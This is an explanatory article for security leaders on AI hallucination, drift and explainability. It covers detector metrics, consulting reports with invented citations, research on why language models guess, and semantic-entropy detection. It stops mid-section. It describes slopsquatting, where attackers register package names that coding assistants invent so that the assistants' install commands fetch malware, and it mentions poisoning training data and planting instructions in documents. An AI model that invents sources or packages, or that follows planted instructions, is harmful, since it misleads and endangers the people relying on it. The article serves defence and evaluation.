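# Hallucination, drift and lack of explainability: how a security leader can assess them

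## What hallucination, drift and lack of explainability are

Hallucination, drift and lack of explainability are three ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system can fail without being attacked. A system hallucinates when it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. It drifts when its accuracy or behaviour changes after testing because the world, the data or the model has changed. It lacks explainability to the extent that people cannot establish why it produced a particular output. These failures are especially awkward for security leaders, whose usual tests are designed to detect intruders.

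### Classifiers, language models and agents

A classifier assigns an input to a category, such as malicious or benign, or gives it a score. Many spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors are classifiers. Developers typically use many examples that people have labelled, and adjust the model until its scores match the labels. The model then scores files or connections that nobody has labelled. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.8, and any score above it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. The score looks like a probability but may not be one, so far fewer than 97 per cent of the files that score 0.97 may be malicious.

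A language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, generates text piece by piece, each a likely continuation of what came before. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. A security team might use one to summarise an incident, turn a plain question into a log search or draft a report for the board. Its errors are more varied than those of a classifier that sorts files into malicious and benign, which can only flag a benign file or miss a malicious one. A language model can get a date, name, cause or source wrong, and the sentence will usually read as well as a correct one.

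An agent is a language model that can use tools and take several steps on its own. An agent doing alert triage, the first decision on a security alert, might search the login records, check an internet address against a list of known attackers, and then act by closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. In Computer Weekly's *Generative and agentic AI in security*, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, mentions other actions, such as blocking users and changing configurations, and warns that small errors can cascade when agents work at machine speed without enforceable limits. An error in one step can lead to more errors because the model uses the result in the next step.

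One product may combine a classifier that raises an alert, an agent that triages it and a language model that writes it up, so an error in the final report may have started at any stage.

### The three failures

If an assistant's summary of a break-in states that the attacker logged in through a contractor's account at 02:14, but the logs contain no such login, that statement is a hallucination. A model can produce one even when it works as designed, because it generates likely continuations of text, and a likely continuation may be false. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "confabulation" in its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), where a footnote records the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software.

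A phishing filter can drift even if nobody alters it. For example, a company might approve a filter in January after it catches 95 of 100 test messages. Over the summer, attackers switch from sending links to sending QR codes. When the company tests the filter again in October, on 100 current messages, it catches 70. A change in the model can have the same effect, for instance when a supplier replaces the language model behind an assistant with a newer version.

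Suppose a classifier gives a connection from the payroll server a score of 0.97, and an analyst has to decide whether to take the server offline the day before payday. If neither she nor the vendor can say what about the connection produced the score, the classifier lacks explainability. Unlike hallucination and drift, this problem can occur even when the output is correct, so the connection may well be malicious.

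A person with access to the logs can find a hallucination in a single output on the first day of use. Detecting drift requires measurements from different dates, because a filter that misses a QR code in October might have missed it in January too. Lack of explainability makes both problems harder to catch. If the analyst sees only a score of 0.97, she can only accept it or ignore it. If she knew that the score was based on a two-day-old security certificate, she could check the certificate. If she then learned that the company had renewed all its certificates that week, she would have found the mistake and probably the start of some drift as well.

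*AI RMF 1.0*, the January 2023 framework that NIST's guidance on generative AI supplements, makes the same point in general terms. A transparent system is not necessarily accurate, but it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, and harder still as the system changes over time. Asking a language model to explain its answer does little to solve this, because the explanation is also generated text. NIST warns that a model may invent logic or citations to support its answer, which can make people trust a wrong answer more.

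### Why a penetration test finds none of them

In a penetration test, hired specialists attack a system as an intruder would and report the ways in that they found. In an access review, managers check which people and programs have rights to a system and remove the rights that nobody needs. Both look for unauthorised use. When both are applied to the phishing filter in October, the testers find no way in and the list of administrators is correct. The program on the server is also byte-for-byte identical to the one the company approved in January, but the filter still misses 30 of every 100 phishing messages.

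NIST treats security and accuracy separately. An AI system may count as secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Accuracy falls under validity and reliability, and NIST lists "inaccurate but secure" systems among the undesirable ones. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for systems already in use. Security monitoring checks whether a system is secure against attacks and misuse, while functionality monitoring checks whether it continues to work as intended. Working at NIST, they reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies.

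They concede that their categories overlap, as they do here. An attacker can deliberately cause wrong outputs by corrupting a model's training data or by planting instructions in a document that a language model will read. A good penetration tester can look for such openings. But the invented login, the ageing filter and the unexplained score arose without an attacker, so closing every opening would not have prevented any of them.

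Ordinary acceptance tests work poorly for AI systems. A buyer can often run conventional software on known inputs, compare the results with the right answers, and rely on it to give the same results next month. Rao and colleagues give two reasons why this is harder with AI. First, AI outputs typically vary even when the input is the same, more so for language models and agents than for classifiers, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Second, most tests before release take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what real users do. Testing therefore has to continue after purchase, on cases that resemble the organisation's own.

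### How much of this falls to the security leader

In Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), 96 per cent of chief information security officers (CISOs) said they are now responsible for AI governance and risk management. Splunk, a Cisco company that sells security monitoring software, sponsored the survey, and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 650 CISOs in nine countries in July and August 2025. Splunk sells AI features to CISOs and so has some interest in finding that AI is their responsibility, which means the exact figure deserves less weight than the general trend. The survey also found that 78 per cent worried about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56 per cent a year earlier.

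Hallucination was the same CISOs' most common worry about agents, cited by 83 per cent, although only 6 per cent were using agents in security work at the time and 40 per cent were using generative AI. The fieldwork is more than a year old, and use has probably grown. Splunk counts missed alerts and false positives as effects of hallucination, but they can also be classification errors. An agent may hallucinate a reassuring log entry and close the alert for a real attack as a result. If a classifier misses the same attack because it scores it at 0.3, below the alert threshold, that is a classification error. Somebody can find the agent's mistake by comparing its account with the logs, but finding the classifier's means investigating an alert that scored below the threshold.

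Responsibility is also less settled than a reader might conclude from the 96 per cent figure. TechTarget's *From security to trust* cites a survey by HackerOne, a security testing company, in which 84 per cent of more than 400 CISOs managed AI security, yet it describes responsibility for AI risk as still distributed across the enterprise. Aaron Weismann, CISO of the health system Main Line Health, told TechTarget that he constantly asks whether an AI system is hallucinating. In the same interview, he listed model accuracy as a concern for data science, and data theft and poisoning as his own. That division can work when a company builds its own model, but a security team that buys a detector from a vendor may have no data scientist examining it.

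Drift and unexpected outputs are also hard to measure. According to TechTarget, CISOs are still working out how to track them, so they often concentrate on what they can measure today, such as data exposure and access controls. Those measurements are useful, but the phishing filter would pass both checks.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

In a hypothetical month, 10,000 alerts arrive and 20 of them are real attacks. A detector catches 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the benign alerts.

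| | Real attacks | Benign alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | about 200 | about 218 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,780 | about 9,782 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are real attacks, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 per cent. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that it treats as harmless, here 2 of 20, or 10 per cent. Recall and the false-negative rate always add up to 100 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are real attacks, here 18 of about 218, or about 8 per cent.

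Nothing has gone wrong with the detector. Benign alerts outnumber attacks by 499 to one, so a small share of the benign ones swamps nearly all of the attacks. The false-positive rate is the share of benign alerts that the detector flags, 2 per cent here, and precision follows from it together with recall and the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

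With the numbers above, precision is 0.0018 ÷ (0.0018 + 0.01996), or about 8.3 per cent. Raising recall to 100 per cent would increase precision only to about 9 per cent, while cutting the false-positive rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would increase it to about 47 per cent.

Eight per cent may be an acceptable result. Analysts now face 218 alerts, one in 12 of them real, instead of 10,000, one in 500 of them real. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a false alarm takes to dismiss and how much damage the two missed attacks do.

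Plain accuracy, the share of all alerts that the detector gets right, is a misleading figure. This detector scores 98 per cent, but one that never flagged anything would score 99.8 per cent because so few alerts are attacks. Precision can also mislead if the vendor chooses the test. On a test of 5,000 attacks and 5,000 benign alerts, the same detector catches 4,500 attacks and raises 100 false alarms, for a precision of 98 per cent. The vendor could truthfully report that figure, yet precision would be 8 per cent at the customer's base rate. NIST asks for accuracy figures to come with details of the method and clearly defined, realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, which for a detector include the base rate. Litan argues in Computer Weekly that detection accuracy is no longer enough as a buying criterion because it leaves out matters such as how the system reaches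 decisions and how anyone monitors it later. A buyer who does not know the base rate behind an accuracy figure cannot rely on it to judge detection either.

All these measures require ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the model. For an alert, that is normally the finding of a person who investigated it. Ground truth may not exist, or the organisation may not have it, and NIST lists this among the ways in which AI differs from traditional software. User feedback is a poor substitute because it records what analysts believed. Cory Minton, a field chief technology officer at Splunk, suggests thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an objective measure of output quality, to keep hallucinations down, but an analyst fooled by the 02:14 login would have pressed thumbs-up.

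Precision is fairly easy to measure because analysts open the flagged alerts anyway. The false-negative rate is much harder to measure. In the example, the two missed attacks are among some 9,782 alerts that nobody opened. Investigating 500 of those at random would be a large job, and the team would have about a one in ten chance of finding at least one of the attacks. A vendor or manager who quotes a false-negative rate for live operation should therefore be able to say where the ground truth came from.

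The same gap lets drift go unnoticed. Suppose attackers change their methods and the detector's recall falls from 90 to 60 per cent, while it treats benign alerts as before. It now misses eight attacks a month instead of two, but the analysts' queue shrinks only from about 218 flags to about 212.

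## A cybersecurity report that cited sources that do not exist

In late 2025 the accounting and consulting firm Ernst & Young (EY) Canada published *Points of Attack: Uncovering Cyber Threats and Fraud in Loyalty Systems*, a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes such as air miles. Its listed authors were two partners and a senior manager. In 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, tried to trace the report's sources and concluded that most of them did not exist. EY then took the report down.

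### What GPTZero found

The report had no footnotes, but a table at the back listed its sources, each with a title, a description and a web address. In GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, Om Ogale writes that almost all of the addresses were broken or fake and that more than half of the titles matched no real source. The titles he could not match included three attributed to publishers a security reader would expect to see: a Gartner study of loyalty fraud, a McKinsey report on loyalty economics and a post by Cisco's Talos threat researchers about attacks on retailers.

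The usual figure is 16 invented sources out of 27, but accounts differ. According to Raconteur, GPTZero found 16 sources that did not exist and another four that "may not exist online". Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* describes the 16 more loosely, as fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken pages. The looser description is safer because GPTZero flagged several entries on the grounds that the address returned a 404 error, the message for a missing page. Ogale concedes that the publisher may have removed one of these sources, a BleepingComputer article on hacked airline accounts. A reader can check such cases by searching the publisher's site for the title or looking up the address in a web archive.

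The $200 billion figure is easier to judge because the report contradicts itself, so no outside source is needed. The executive summary gives $200 billion as the value of all loyalty points in the world, of which 30 to 50 per cent go unused. Page 10 gives it as the value of the unused points alone, which would put the total at $400 billion if half of all points go unused, or about $667 billion if 30 per cent do. The source table cites a 2023 Forbes article for the total and the McKinsey report for the unused points. GPTZero could find neither, although a real Forbes article from 2020 uses the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy".

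The McKinsey reference is older than EY's report. Six months earlier, the British trade magazine Financial IT ran a blog post that put the value of idle points at more than $200 billion a year and listed "McKinsey & Company: Loyalty Economics Report (2022)" among its sources. EY's table has the same reference, word for word. A person or a program therefore probably copied the false reference from an existing page rather than inventing it.

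GPTZero profits when people worry about invented citations, so its claims about its own product need some care. Fortune (2026) describes the tool as searching the open web and academic databases for each cited work, and reports the company's claim that it is more than 99 per cent accurate. The KPMG instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* makes the narrower claim that the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, but has a higher false-positive rate because it flags anything it cannot verify online. The 99 per cent is therefore a recall figure, and the earlier arithmetic on base rates applies. Raconteur cites a study in which 2 per cent of the citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network, an online repository, were invented. At that rate, 1,000 citations would include 20 invented ones. If the tool wrongly flagged a hypothetical 5 per cent of genuine citations, it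 would catch nearly all of the 20 but also flag 49 genuine ones, so fewer than three flags in ten would be right. That is fine if a person checks every flag, and Ogale writes that a colleague did so for the EY report.

Raconteur also reports that GPTZero's text detector gave a 72 per cent chance that AI had produced the entire report. Readers cannot check that figure, but they do not need it, because a reference to a nonexistent study is worthless whether a model or a person made it up. EY told the Financial Times that it was reviewing the circumstances of the publication and that the report was unconnected to client work. In the statement that Computing quotes, EY does not say whether AI wrote the text.

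### Three checks on a citation

A reader can check whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is the original source of the claim. A citation can pass one of these checks and fail another, though people tend to treat them as a single task, "checking the references".

In October 2025, KPMG International published a report on customer experience and AI agents with 45 citations. GPTZero judged that five pointed accurately to a real source, 28 resembled a real source but had an altered title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to match to any source. It then compared the 33 citations it could match with the claims they were meant to support. Twelve supported the claim, seven supported part of it and 14 did not support it.

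The two checks often gave different results. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim. Of the 16 that GPTZero classed as hallucinations because of wrong details, six led to a source that supported the claim. A program that checks only for existence would therefore have passed some of the worst citations and failed some usable ones. One citation was meant to show that the railway company JR East uses AI agents to predict disruptions, but it led to a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. Another led to a real account of the Dutch telecoms company KPN, but the "agents" it describes are people.

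Readers have to trace a claim back through the pages that repeat it to find its original source. EY wrote that 72 per cent of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud, crediting a 2019 post by the payment processor Paystone on page 6 and a summary by the fraud prevention company Forter on page 11. Both sources exist and contain the figure. It seems to come from a 2017 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which would make it about eight years old when EY published it. EY also wrote on page 6 that attacks on loyalty programmes had risen 89 per cent since 2019, but on page 11 it gave the same rise for 2018 to 2019 only. Forter's index partly confirms the version on page 11.

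This check becomes harder once others have repeated the claim. The Canberra Times referred to the EY report in an article that more than 60 Australian newspapers carried. A researcher who searches for one of the report's figures might find dozens of newspapers that seem to confirm it but all rely on a single source. GPTZero also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long it takes on average to detect loyalty fraud, and all three drew on the EY report in their answers. An analyst who uses such an assistant may pick up the report's figures without having heard of the report.

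### Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and Accenture

Deloitte has admitted using AI in two government reports. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, writes that its Australian firm disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a language model service, in a welfare study with nonexistent references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The firm repaid part of the fee. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI to support a small number of citations in a health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, and stood by the recommendations. According to The Indian Express, KPMG withdrew its report and promised a review after UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed its claims about their use of AI. PwC's Middle East firm is correcting "a limited number" of citations in the four reports that GPTZero examined, but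 The Irish Times notes that it did not explain the errors. Accenture has been accused of publishing as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies, as Cawley (2026) reported on 7 November in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*.

### Why a language model invents a source

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives the most developed explanation. Nature published a revised version in April 2026. The explanation covers both how developers first train a model and how they later grade it.

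In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to imitate its training text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model trained on enough text gets them right even in new sentences. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text does not contain a person's birthday, the model has no basis for choosing the right date over the 364 wrong ones. Because it imitates text, it will still tend to complete a sentence about that person's birthday with a date.

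Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing generation with a sorting test. Half of the items in the test are valid statements from the training text and half are random, plausible errors. Any language model can take this test: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

share of errors generated ≥ 2 × share of test items sorted wrongly − two correction terms

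The factor of two appears because each half of the test contributes only half of the score. One correction term is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is tiny for birthdays. The other measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies in the text, and pretraining tends to make that small too. So a model that misclassifies 10 per cent of the items will generate errors about 20 per cent of the time or more, even if its training text contains no errors.

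"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. The share of facts that appear once is therefore a guide to how many facts are missing from the training text. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

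A citation contains both kinds of material. Its form is regular, with a known publisher, a plausible title and a recent year. Whether Wired ever ran an article under that title is a one-off fact. That fits EY's table, which lists real publishers alongside many titles that do not exist, but this is an inference because EY has not explained how the table was made. The McKinsey reference was already on the web, so it needs a different explanation. Kalai and colleagues list copied errors as a separate cause, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out".

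Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors. The second part of the explanation is that some errors survive because of how models are tested. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that declines to answer has none. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses scores higher, and developers choose and adjust their models by these scores. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

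Asking a model not to guess may not stop it from guessing. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

### A score that makes guessing expensive

Their remedy is to charge for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the person setting the test wants before the model answers. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

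p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is zero when p equals t, so answering is better than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, which the Nature version corrects.) A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model scores better by abstaining.

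| Required confidence t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The top row is the usual way of scoring, under which any guess scores better than no answer. A security leader can also use the table to work back from the harm an error would do to how confident the tool should be before it answers. If a wrong statement in a board report does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the tool should answer only if it is at least 90 per cent likely to be right. For a list of ideas that an analyst will check anyway, 50 per cent may be enough.

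Several national exams have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it, and that the main tests should adopt this scheme. They doubt that special hallucination tests will change much while the main tests still reward guessing.

### Similar accuracy, very different errors

*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The last three rows of the table apply the penalties above to those results.

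| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

A buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would choose o4-mini, which gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. But more than half of the answers the newer model did give were also wrong, and under any of these penalties a model that said "I don't know" 100 times would have outscored both. Neither model was told of a penalty, though, and results on such obscure questions are weak evidence of how often a model would misreport a log file. Even so, an accuracy figure is of little use to a buyer without the error and abstention rates.

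For the Nature version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran SimpleQA on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, stating the scoring in each question. They report that the models abstained more as the required confidence rose, but not enough, and all four scored below zero at both 75 and 90 per cent. At the 75 per cent setting, a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, so a score below zero means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong. At the 90 per cent setting, the same arithmetic gives more than a tenth.

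They also tried having the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the penalties stated, it improved every model's score.

All four models date from 2025, so a buyer should ask for the same three figures on the model being sold. There are more recent counts of invented references in published work, but they depend on how many authors use AI and how carefully they check, as well as on how often the models invent references. Raconteur cites a study in The Lancet that found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers by early 2026 (about one in 176), twelve times the 2023 rate.

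An organisation can also produce its own figures. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, which he could vouch for. A security team can run a similar test by asking an assistant questions about 50 closed incidents, including some details that nobody ever established, and counting the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### Objections to the explanation

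One difficulty is defining what counts as a fact. The theory grew out of earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026), which uses the same framework, states that it has no notion of truth beyond the training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. A false statement copied from the training text would not count as a hallucination, and the McKinsey reference could pass as a fact. The newer papers define errors as falsehoods, but their proofs assume that the training text contains none. They therefore explain invented falsehoods better than repeated ones, and the EY report seems to contain both.

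The evidence for the second part is also thinner than the mathematics might suggest. In a talk, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The later experiment shows that different scoring makes a safeguard look better or worse, but not that a model developed under the new scoring would hallucinate less, because nobody in the study trained one. Simple arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's score under the usual scoring. It is plausible, but untested, that this is the main reason hallucination persists.

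Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say it is not, and give the counterexample of a system with a database of answers and a calculator that responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but hardly anyone would buy it. They also cite theoretical work by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and others suggesting that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or give up part of the range of valid output. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a model can avoid errors by abstaining, and the remaining dispute is about how much abstention users will accept. A busy team might stop using a triage assistant within a week if it declined 52 of every 100 questions.

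The scoring scheme also fits short questions better than reports. A 44-page document contains hundreds of claims of varying importance, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories for such text. Web search reduces hallucination, but they point out that the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

### What a leader could have asked

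Whoever approved *Points of Attack* could probably have stopped it by asking its three authors who had opened each source and where in it the cited claim appeared. Asking this requires no knowledge of how language models work.

A good answer gives a name for every source and the passage that supports the claim. If a source only repeats a figure, the answer identifies the original and its date. It also includes the claims the writers cut for lack of support, since a check of 27 sources that changes nothing is a little suspicious. "The tool adds the citations" is a bad answer. A clean result from a citation checker is a partial answer, because it shows at most that the sources exist. The same question works for an AI-written incident summary, with log entries in place of articles.

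## Coding assistants that recommend software packages that do not exist

An invented software package is more dangerous than an invented citation because anyone can create the package later. Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. The main registries are the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a developer asks a coding assistant (a language model that writes programs) for help, the answer often names a package to install. If the package does not exist, the install command fails and wastes little time, but if an attacker has since registered the name, the command downloads the attacker's code, which can run during installation.

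Security researcher Seth Larson coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to BleepingComputer's *AI-hallucinated code dependencies become new supply chain risk* (2025). Typosquatting, an older attack, relies on people mistyping a popular package's name. In slopsquatting, the attacker asks a popular assistant many programming questions, notes which recommended packages are missing from the registry, and registers those names. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, according to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Churilov, an independent researcher, asked five models some 200,000 questions and estimates the fees at about $1,160.

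### How often assistants invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of this problem in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. About half the tasks came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Because code alone does not reliably show which packages it needs, they read any install commands in the answers and also asked each model, in two ways, which packages the user would need. They compared every name with the full lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

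Of 2.23 million recommendations, 440,445 (19.7 per cent) named a package that was not on the lists. The commercial models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT, averaged 5.2 per cent, and the open models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 21.7 per cent. Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43 per cent of the requests and never for 39 per cent. A recurring name is more useful to an attacker, who can expect other users to receive it too.

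In April 2026 Churilov ran the same tasks on five newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2). Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the best models in 2024. DeepSeek, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8 per cent, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among the strongest ones. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov took package names from install commands and the lines of code that load packages, rather than asking the models for a list. The tasks have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

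There were 104 names that all five models invented. An attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of four different suppliers.

A buyer comparing models may rank them differently depending on whether invented packages are measured as a share of packages or of answers. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages (5.0 per cent of those it mentioned) but the lowest share of answers containing one (2.2 per cent), because it declined or gave no usable code for nearly a third of the tasks. Across the five models, 2.2 to 3.4 per cent of answers contained at least one invented package. A development team that makes 1,000 similar requests a week would receive 22 to 34 such answers.

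Small models are still much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7 per cent of the Python packages they recommended. Giving them relevant information from an outside source before they answered reduced the rate to 11.5 per cent. A company that runs a small model on its own computers to keep its code private may therefore see invented packages as often as in 2024.

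### What attackers have done with the names

In the best-known case, a researcher named Lanyado registered a harmless package as a test, using a name that models had hallucinated, huggingface-cli. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the security company Aikido. Someone at Alibaba had copied the hallucinated install command into the instructions for one of the company's public projects.

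In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the package name react-codeshift before an attacker could. The name combines those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and nobody had planted it. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) reports that coding agents had spread instructions containing the name across 237 code repositories, and that agents were still trying to install the package every day. It also describes a malicious package, unused-imports, that models had named instead of a legitimate package with a longer name.

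Aikido and Xygeni both sell security software, and a download count does not show how many systems would have been harmed. Churilov's results are less alarming. Of 2,282 names that the five models invented in April 2026, people had registered 25, about 1 per cent, by early November. At least one of those 25 packages contained malware. Churilov had also accidentally published the list of 104 shared names, which stayed public for six months. People registered those names no more often than the unpublished ones, although the groups were so small that only a large difference would have shown up. Perhaps more worrying, the models suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages the registries had since removed.

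The attack works, but most invented names still don't match any existing package. A company that takes no precautions will probably avoid harm on any given day, but a single malicious installation could expose its passwords and source code.

### Asking the same question ten times

Package names are useful for comparing methods of detecting hallucination because researchers can usually check a registry to see whether a name is real. Most statements in an incident summary cannot be checked this way, so researchers have looked for signs of hallucination in the answers themselves.

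A person who is making something up often tells a different story each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this idea into a three-step measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024).

1. Put the same question to the model several times. They used ten answers, with the model's randomness setting, called temperature, high enough for the answers to differ.
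2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are one answer to a question about the capital of France, although the words differ.
3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups: H = −Σ p ln p. Here p is the share of answers in a group, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up over all groups.

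Suppose a developer asks ten times which package can read a certain type of log file. Six answers name one package, three name another and one names a third. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

| How ten answers divide | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| All ten differ | 2.30 |

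The operator picks a threshold and treats answers that score above it as suspect. This version needs only the answers, so a customer can use it on a hosted model. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two perform about equally well.

In tests on 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.79). Chance would give 50 per cent, and entropy without the grouping step gave 69. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old, and the AUROC is an average over all possible thresholds, so a buyer still needs the recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold the product uses.

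Some false alarms come from how the method groups answers. When one of the models answered "1998" in some attempts and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer. Package recommendations can also cause false alarms because several real packages can often do the same job, so ten answers that name three good packages get the same 0.90 score as ten that name three invented ones.

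### When the invention repeats

If all ten answers name the same invented package, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if they all named a real one. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not deal with consistent errors. In the package study, 43 per cent of the invented names appeared in all ten repeats, so a test that repeats the question would probably have missed many of them. The test's actual miss rate may differ from 43 per cent, because an answer can name several packages and the others may have varied between repeats.

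The size of the blind spot depends on the material. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama 3 model answered general-knowledge questions from the SQuAD dataset and gave ten identical answers for about 12 per cent of its hallucinations. The blind spot also depends on temperature. Spracklen and colleagues found that models invent fewer packages at low temperature, but *HACK* (2025) reports that Mistral models gave more of their false answers with apparent certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. A vendor who lowers the temperature might therefore reduce the number of invented packages but make the remaining ones harder to detect in this way.

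Long answers add another difficulty. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of false claims within a single answer. The false claims that followed the first had semantic entropy 28 to 34 per cent lower and were nearly four times as numerous. For example, once a model has invented a login in an incident summary, it may describe what the intruder did next quite consistently. This single-author preprint tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the models most companies buy.

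Rephrasing the question may catch some repeated errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear with rephrasing from errors that recur whatever the wording, which it calls "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, and NIST uses it for hallucination in general. A buyer whose vendor promises to detect confabulations should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

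### Checking an answer against documents

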